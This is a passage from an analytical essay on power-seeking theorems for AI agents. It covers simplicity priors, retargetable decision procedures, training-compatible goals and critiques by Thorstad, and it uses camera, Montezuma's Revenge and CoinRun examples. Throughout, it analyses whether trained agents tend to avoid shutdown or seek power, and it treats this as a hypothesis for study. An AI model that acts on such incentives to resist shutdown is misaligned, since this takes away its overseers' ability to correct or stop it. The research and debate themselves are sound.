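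A large n therefore seems to allow for a strong bias towards certain goals, and many people expect real goals to be biased towards simplicity. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a function on a chosen universal computer (one that can run any program). A simplicity prior gives a function with complexity K a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

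A reader asked whether Turner's results for histories would survive such a prior, and Rohin Shah answered that the numbers would change but the conclusion probably would not. For each reward function that does not avoid death, there are N others that do. A program can compute any of these N functions by running the original function's program and then applying a permutation. Shah assumed that the permutation adds only a small, constant number of bits, so each of the N functions would have nearly the same weight as the original.

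Ofer objected that the program has to specify which of the N permutations to apply. This takes about log₂N bits, which is 2 bits for the small camera's four partners and about 651 bits for the webcam's 10¹⁹⁶. These bits divide each partner's weight by N. If the rest of the added program takes c bits, each partner has 2⁻ᶜ/N times the original's weight. All N together therefore have 2⁻ᶜ times the original's weight, which doesn't depend on N and is no more than the weight of a single partner that the program could specify without an index.

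Shah accepted the extra log N bits but thought the conclusion was similar. He argued that power-seeking would still be guaranteed to be at worst slightly less probable than its opposite, and he expected the true figure to be higher. Ofer answered that c is not small, because the program must include a description of the environment and code to check each candidate permutation. Even for a very simple environment, this would take well over 100 bits, so the partners' guaranteed weight would be less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹) of the original's. Shah then retracted his claim. He still thought similar results were likely in practice, but he considered the case for them weaker and the effect probably weaker too.

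Turner had made the same mistake in a theorem about rewards attached to states. He had claimed that a simplicity prior gives power-seeking reward functions at least a certain fraction of the weight it gives the others, and that this fraction does not depend on the environment. His proof supplied the environment as input to the program that searches for a permutation, but did not count the length of that input. As he explained in a correction, any string would then have a short description, because a short program can copy its input to its output. The corrected bound weakens as the environment becomes more complex.

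One reader of the theorem thought a weak bound might still matter, because power-seeking functions need only be simpler than the ones designers want. If the simplest function were 20 bits simpler than any designers want, and permuting it added 15 bits, then some power-seeking function would be 5 bits simpler than any function they want. Turner pointed out that the simplest function is probably a constant one, which makes every option optimal however we permute it.

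Turner suspected that the true probability of power-seeking was far above his bound, because many permutations would work and they were unlikely to all be complex. But a simplicity prior limits how much adding up the permutations can raise the guarantee. Their weights 2⁻ᴷ sum to at most 1, so the partners' guaranteed weight cannexceed the original's. This argument could show that power-seeking is about as probable as its opposite, but not that it is more probable.

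The same reasoning also works in reverse, although none of these discussions applied it that way. Any program for a utility that strictly favours survival and has a single best reachable history can be turned into a program for a utility that favours death, by adding code that finds this history and swaps its value with that of the frozen history. The added code needs no index, because the original utility already determines which history to swap. If this code takes d bits, and each function gets the combined weight of all the programs that output it, then the survival-favouring utilities with a single best reachable history outweigh those that favour death by at most 2ᵈ to 1.

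This limit does not depend on the number of surviving histories. If d is 100, the advantage of survival cannot exceed about 10³⁰ to 1. The webcam's ratio of 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 would require at least 651 bits of added code. A simplicity prior may still favour survival heavily, but how heavily would depend on which goals have short programs, not on the number of histories.

### Simple goals about actions

Turner made a different argument about utilities over action-observation histories, concluding that a simplicity prior would change the numbers but would not create a tendency to survive. A short program can assign 1 to a history if the agent takes a particular action at a particular step, after a particular beginning, and 0 otherwise. Such programs exist for every action and every step, and their lengths differ only a little.

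This shows that each action has some simple utility that rewards it, but not that the total weights balance. Utilities that ignore the actions could unbalance them. These utilities are a negligible share when all utilities count equally, but a simplicity prior may give them substantial weight, because a program can ignore the actions by never reading them, which takes no extra code. If they had half the weight, and survival were best for 80% of that half and 50% of the other half, survival would be best for 65% of the total weight.

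A short list of simple goals for the two-pixel camera makes the point concrete. Twelve of them require a particular pixel to be on, or to be off, at a particular step. The other six require the agent to choose a particular button at a particular step. A history is worth 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it does not:

| Kind of goal | Strictly for survival | Strictly for death | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
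| A pixel is on or off at one step | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The agent chooses a button at one step | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The goals about actions are balanced, as Turner expected, but the goals about images are not, so the whole list favours survival by seven to three. The swap that would balance the list turns most goals about images into complicated goals about both images and actions, which are not on the list. The ratio also depends on which goals are listed. It would fall to seven to five if the list included "the image does not change at step 2" and the same goal for step 3, which are met only if the camera freezes.

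In the dispute over the action log, Ofer expected a simplicity prior to have much the same effect as considering only goals that ignore the log, because very few of the goals that depend on it are simple. Turner thought this was far from obvious. Neither of them proved whether simple utilities over action-observation histories split evenly or favour survival. For observation histories, all that remained after Shah's retraction was his expectation that something like the original result would hold.

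### Simple on which computer?

A proof would also have to specify the universal computer, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on it. The choice can matter, although many people treat it as a detail because switching computers changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make AIXI, whose beliefs about its environment come from a simplicity prior, misbehave drastically.

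A post on *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* applies the same idea to an agent's goals. It examines how likely training is to produce a value function that would be catastrophic to optimise, if simpler functions are more likely, and finds that the probability can be almost anything. For example, suppose a computer outputs a particular catastrophic function unless its program begins with ten zeros, in which case it runs the rest of the program. The computer is still universal, because it can run any program after ten zeros. But if each bit of the program comes from a fair coin toss, it outputs the catastrophic function at least 1,023 times out of 1,024. Requiring more zeros brings the probability as close to 1 as we like. If the computer outputs a harmless function by default instead, the probability of catastrophe can be made as small as we like.

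The choice of computer can likewise make a simplicity prior favour survival or death in the camera example. The limits of 2⁻ᶜ and 2ᵈ still hold, but c and d are program lengths, and they grow when the computer requires longer prefixes. A useful bound would require a computer on which the short programs correspond to the functions that a real training process learns easily. The post suggests choosing such a computer, but notes that this is difficult.

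A commenter on the post questioned whether simplicity is the right weighting for learned goals. Training uses a massive amount of data, and the resulting function could well be about as complex as the information in that data. If so, a prior that concentrates on short programs would give most of its weight to goals that training rarely produces.

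## Decision procedures that do not optimise, and trained agents

Even if training gives an agent a goal, the agent may settle for a good outcome, choose partly at random, or never discover its best option. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover many such agents, because the results require a decision procedure to be retargetable, not optimal.

### Retargetability

Suppose an agent's choice depends on a setting θ, such as its utility function. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X. A setting favours A over B if p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ). The decision procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If every permutation of a setting is also a possible setting, then at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A.

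The n-fold version drops that proviso and gives a stronger result. For each orbit, there must be n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they act on a possible setting θ that favours A:

- Each permutation turns θ into a setting that favours B.
- The new setting is also a possible setting.
- Different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

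In each orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour B as favour A. The proof uses the same counting argument as for maximisers.

This argument does not require a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and escapes otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves him, so n is 5. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, because no permutation changes what it does.

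### Six ways to choose

When the setting is a utility function, many familiar procedures meet the conditions. Turner and Tadepalli proved that all of the following have the same n as a maximiser, if B contains n copies of A and the permutations map the whole menu onto itself:

| Procedure | How the agent chooses from the menu of lotteries |
|---|---|
| Maximising | Takes a lottery with the highest expected utility |
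| Minimising | Takes a lottery with the lowest expected utility |
| Satisficing | Picks at random among lotteries whose expected utility reaches a threshold |
| Boltzmann choice | Picks each lottery with probability proportional to e^(expected utility/T), where T is a fixed "temperature" |
| Best of k | Draws k lotteries at random and takes the best of them |
| Quantilising | Picks at random from the top fraction of the menu, such as the best tenth |

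They also proved a general result for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the lotteries on the menu. Suppose an agent using such a procedure is more likely to choose from A than from B under a utility function u, and let φ swap A with a copy of it, A′, inside B. As in the proof for maximisers, relabelling the lotteries and the utility function together leaves every expected utility unchanged. Replacing u with φ·u therefore swaps the agent's probabilities of choosing from A and from A′. Under u, the agent is less likely to choose from A′ than from A, because A′ is part of B. Under φ·u, it is therefore more likely to choose from A′, and so from B, than from A.

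The tendency depends on one side having more outcomes that a change of utilities can lead the agent to choose. It does not require the agent to pursue a goal competently, since the theorem covers an agent that seeks the worst outcome as well as one that seeks the best.

The outcomes can again be whole histories. With utilities over observation histories, n is 4 for the two-pixel camera and 10¹⁹⁶ for the webcam with 10,000 pixels, whichever of these procedures the agent uses. With utilities over action-observation histories, death and survival each contain a copy of the other, so as many variants favour death as survival. Tarsney describes the theorems from reinforcement learning, including this one, as assuming that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards or was trained to do so. The general result is broader, because it allows any utilities over a finite set of outcomes.

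### A satisficer at the camera

Suppose the five image histories that the agent can reach in the two-pixel camera have the values 1 to 5 in some order. A satisficer picks at random among the histories that reach its threshold. The table shows how often it favours survival across all possible orders. (The camera figures here and below follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

| Threshold | Histories that reach it | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier | Average chance of survival |
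|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With a threshold of 5, the satisficer is a maximiser. With a threshold of 4, the frozen history is acceptable in two fifths of the orders, and in those orders the agent freezes the camera half the time. With lower thresholds, the agent never favours death, because at least two of the surviving histories are always acceptable. But it still dies in a fifth of cases on average, because the procedure ignores which history is which and so picks each of the five equally often across all the orders.

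If the histories also record actions, there are eight, four for survival and four for death. A satisficer that accepts the best two favours survival in 21% of the orders, favours death in another 21%, and is equally likely to choose either in the rest. Its average chance of survival is 50%.

A maximiser whose utility ignores actions behaves the same whether or not the menu lists the actions, but a satisficer can behave differently. If every history is acceptable, a satisficer that picks one at random survives 80% of the time when choosing among the five image histories, but 50% of the time when choosing among the eight action-observation histories.

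Boltzmann choice has the same feature. Suppose the frozen images have utility 1, all other images have utility 0, and T is 1. An agent that chooses among image histories dies with probability e/(e + 4), or about 40%. An agent that chooses among action-observation histories dies with probability 4e/(4e + 4), or about 73%, because the frozen images now appear in four of its options. With these procedures, the tendency to survive depends both on which options the agent treats as separate and on which ones its utility function can value differently.

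### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish redirecting an agent's next action from redirecting the final outcome. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose the designer assigns a reward to each of these actions and the agent takes the one with the highest reward. Swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for any of the other four redirects the agent, so n is 4, and the agent chooses something other than "down" in at least four fifths of the variants. The same holds for a simple learner that tries the actions many times, estimates their rewards, and then picks the one with the highest estimate.

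Now suppose the player will die unless the first action is "down". A procedure steered by rewards for actions still chooses something else in most variants, so it tends to die. A procedure steered by rewards for outcomes tends to choose "down", because most outcomes can be reached only that way. For example, if each of the four fatal actions leads to a different final screen and survival makes 1,000 others possible, "down" is optimal in 1,000 of every 1,004 variants without ties. Both procedures are retargetable, but they have opposite tendencies. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful to designers.

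The same contrast applies to random choice. They note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Similarly, pressing the camera's buttons at random is different from picking one of its image histories at random.

The theorem for quantilisers assumes random choice of the second kind, because it gives every available lottery equal weight. A quantiliser could instead rank the results of random button presses, half of which freeze the camera. If it picks at random from the best half of the results, it freezes the camera half the time on average.

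Many learners fall between these extremes, because they discover outcomes by trying actions. For example, a learner might play some practice episodes of the two-pixel camera by pressing random buttons, and then repeat whichever image history it liked best. If its utilities come from a symmetric distribution without ties, it survives with probability 50% after one practice episode, 55% after three and 73% after ten. The probability approaches 80% as practice continues.

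Limited exploration makes a much larger difference with the 10,000-pixel webcam. Suppose a learner starts half of its practice episodes by flipping pixel 1, which freezes the image, and half by flipping pixel 2, and then flips pixels at random. After 1,000 episodes, it has seen the frozen history and about 500 different surviving ones. It therefore prefers death for about one in 500 utility functions, compared with one in 10¹⁹⁶ for an agent that can consider every history. To match that agent, a planner would have to know the environment's rules and be able to find the best of the histories it has never tried.

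### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's longer 2022 discussion of Montezuma's Revenge connects retargetability with exploration. It is an argument about what learning algorithms would do, not an experiment. An ideal player that can search every sequence of 1,000 actions can reach more final screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it.

Nobody can run that search, so Turner and Tadepalli instead consider reinforcement learning with a feature-based reward, in which the designer gives a weight to each kind of item the player can hold at the end (keys, swords, torches and amulets). They ask whether swapping the weights can make a learner leave the first room when it would otherwise stay there.

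DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room under any choice of weights. It never receives the rewards in other rooms, so they cannot affect what it learns, and no permutation of the weights can redirect it to those rooms.

The first room contains only a key. A better explorer might reach three more rooms, where it can find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the weights are positive and all different. They argue that if this learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights will make it leave to get the sword. But they also list finishing with both items as a possibility, which is always worth more than the key alone. A learner that found this combination would leave under any positive weights, so the swap is needed only for a learner that misses it.

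Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, to be even more retargetable. They speculated that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. For example, if only the starting position is rewarded, any reasonable learner stays put. If the designer moves the reward to the end of the game, only a learner that explores well will reach it. They concluded that reinforcement learning agents in 2022 posed little danger of resisting shutdown because they could not learn the complex sequences of actions required, not because their objectives gave them no reason to resist.

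This makes it plausible that the tendency grows with ability, at least for rewards that depend on distant outcomes. But if designers can redirect an algorithm towards many outcomes, they can also direct it towards the one they want. Retargetability does not determine which reward they will choose, or what an agent will learn from it. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals match human interests, but add that nobody yet knew how to ensure this for highly intelligent agents.

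### Reward and goals

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his 2021 post on histories. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His main reason was that the post treats a reward function as if it were the agent's utility function. In practice, reward usually guides changes to a neural network during training, making actions followed by high reward more likely. The resulting network need not represent the reward or try to obtain it, and real networks do not follow optimal policies.

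The note removes one reason to think that training produces agents that maximise a utility over histories, but it does not affect the counts for such agents. Turner added that his later work on retargetability had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically.

The retargetability theorem is compatible with his point if we treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its setting and the trained agent's behaviour as its outcome. The theorem then requires that permuting the rewards redirects the behaviour, but not that the agent wants reward. Whether a real training process meets this requirement is an empirical question.

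Turner and Tadepalli answered, explicitly as speculation, that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals of its own, represented inside the network, and that different rewards would probably instil different goals. They compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replied that this conjecture goes well beyond what they had proved and needs its own detailed argument.

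### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make a more explicit argument about trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which is a reward function over states and may differ from the reward its designers used. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that training. When the designers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

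Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. They assume rewards are never negative and the agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once. Some of the other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the expected number of visits to such a state is greater than 1, even with later visits discounted.

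Suppose shutdown is optimal under some training-compatible goal. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any of these recurrent states, because a single visit to it is worth more than repeated visits to any of them. If we swap its reward with that of a recurrent state, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap changes no reward from training, and each recurrent state gives a different swap. So if n recurrent states meet the condition, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit within the training-compatible set. More states meet the condition as the discount rate approaches 1.

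Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them:

- Training gives the agent a goal.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to future rewards.
- No state from training is reachable in the new situation.

The argument also seems to need the reverse of the last assumption. If the agent could have reached the new states during training but chose not to, a high reward there might have made that choice a mistake. Swapping rewards could then produce a goal that no longer fits the training.

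The assumptions about rewards also favour survival on their own. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a single state where the agent can stay forever. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying there is worth 10 times that state's reward, while the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 95%, although the theorem guarantees only at least 50%. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, it chooses shutdown with probability 95%. If the agent also collected the shutdown reward at every later step, the probability would be 50% in both cases. Each choice leads to only one state, so the 95% comes from how long the rewards last, not from the number of options.

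The idea of a training-compatible goal also applies to utilities over histories. Suppose an agent trains on a two-pixel camera that never freezes. It can produce eight image histories, one for each sequence of buttons, and it learns to produce its favourite. It then faces the usual camera. If it flips pixel 1 first, it gets the frozen history, which it has never seen. Assume the agent knows the new rules and the values of all nine histories come from a symmetric distribution without ties.

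If its favourite history starts with pixel 2, the agent can still produce it. It prefers the freeze only if the frozen history is better than all eight histories from training, so it survives with probability 8/9. If its favourite starts with pixel 1, the agent can no longer produce it, and the probability of survival falls to 32/45, or about 71%. Unlike in Krakovna and Kramar's setting, some of the agent's options here are familiar from training, so what it learned affects how likely it is to survive.

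Unlike the planner, an agent that had learned only a habit of pressing certain buttons would always survive if the habit began with pixel 2, and always freeze the camera if it began with pixel 1. In training it would behave just as the planner does, so we could not tell from that behaviour alone which kind of agent we had.

*The Veto Variable* points out that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytical, not experimental, and that it still relies on an idealisation because it replaces the assumption of optimality with one about training. It leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

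### Thorstad's objections

Besides asking how far agents would go to gain power, Thorstad questions where the theorems fit into the argument for catastrophe. He thinks avoiding shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of that argument, where it would explain why people could not simply switch off an agent already trying to disempower them. "Power" in Turner and colleagues' theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so, as Thorstad notes, an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

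He also objects that the models describe agents capable enough to overpower humanity that still make decisions like simple reinforcement learners. The retargetability theorem answers part of this objection, since it covers any choice determined by expected utilities, however sophisticated the reasoning behind it. It does not cover an agent that refuses certain actions whatever their expected utility. A utility over action-observation histories could express such a refusal, but in the standard deterministic case, counting over arbitrary utilities of that kind yields no tendency to survive.

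Another objection, from Thorstad, is that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about how people design agents shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Tarsney argues that a default tendency could still matter if it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed it, because a capable agent might then still have it. But Tarsney is unsure how hard this will be, and the theorems do not settle it.

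In his 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on their permutations. The count matters only if the agent could easily have had the permuted values instead.

Thorstad doubts this, and gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange these values make some crime the best option. Adding more crimes would raise that fraction, but would hardly raise the chance that someone with his upbringing would commit one.

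Krakovna and Kramar's argument predates this objection but partly answers it. It counts only permutations that fit the agent's training, so it would exclude values that the agent's past behaviour rules out. But drawing a goal at random from those that remain assumes that nothing the agent learned in familiar situations carries over to new ones. Someone who has learned not to rob old ladies will probably not rob the first young man they meet. If learned values generalise in this way, most of the permutations counted are very unlikely to describe the agent.

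How well trained agents generalise is an empirical question. Thorstad argues that agents misgeneralise less as they become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, and that many of the known failures involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that the model can recognise the plan as wrong, but weaker evidence about what a model would do when acting on its own over a long task. Thorstad also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in his 2024 paper.

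*The Veto Variable* argues, without counting goals, that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down too early makes success less likely, so an agent with that goal has some reason to prevent early shutdown. This reason applies to a particular agent with a particular goal, so Thorstad's point about permutations does not affect it. The paper concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so does not predict what the agent will do. The argument also applies only to goals that require the agent to keep operating. For example, an agent at the two-pixel camera that values the frozen history most loses nothing when the camera freezes.
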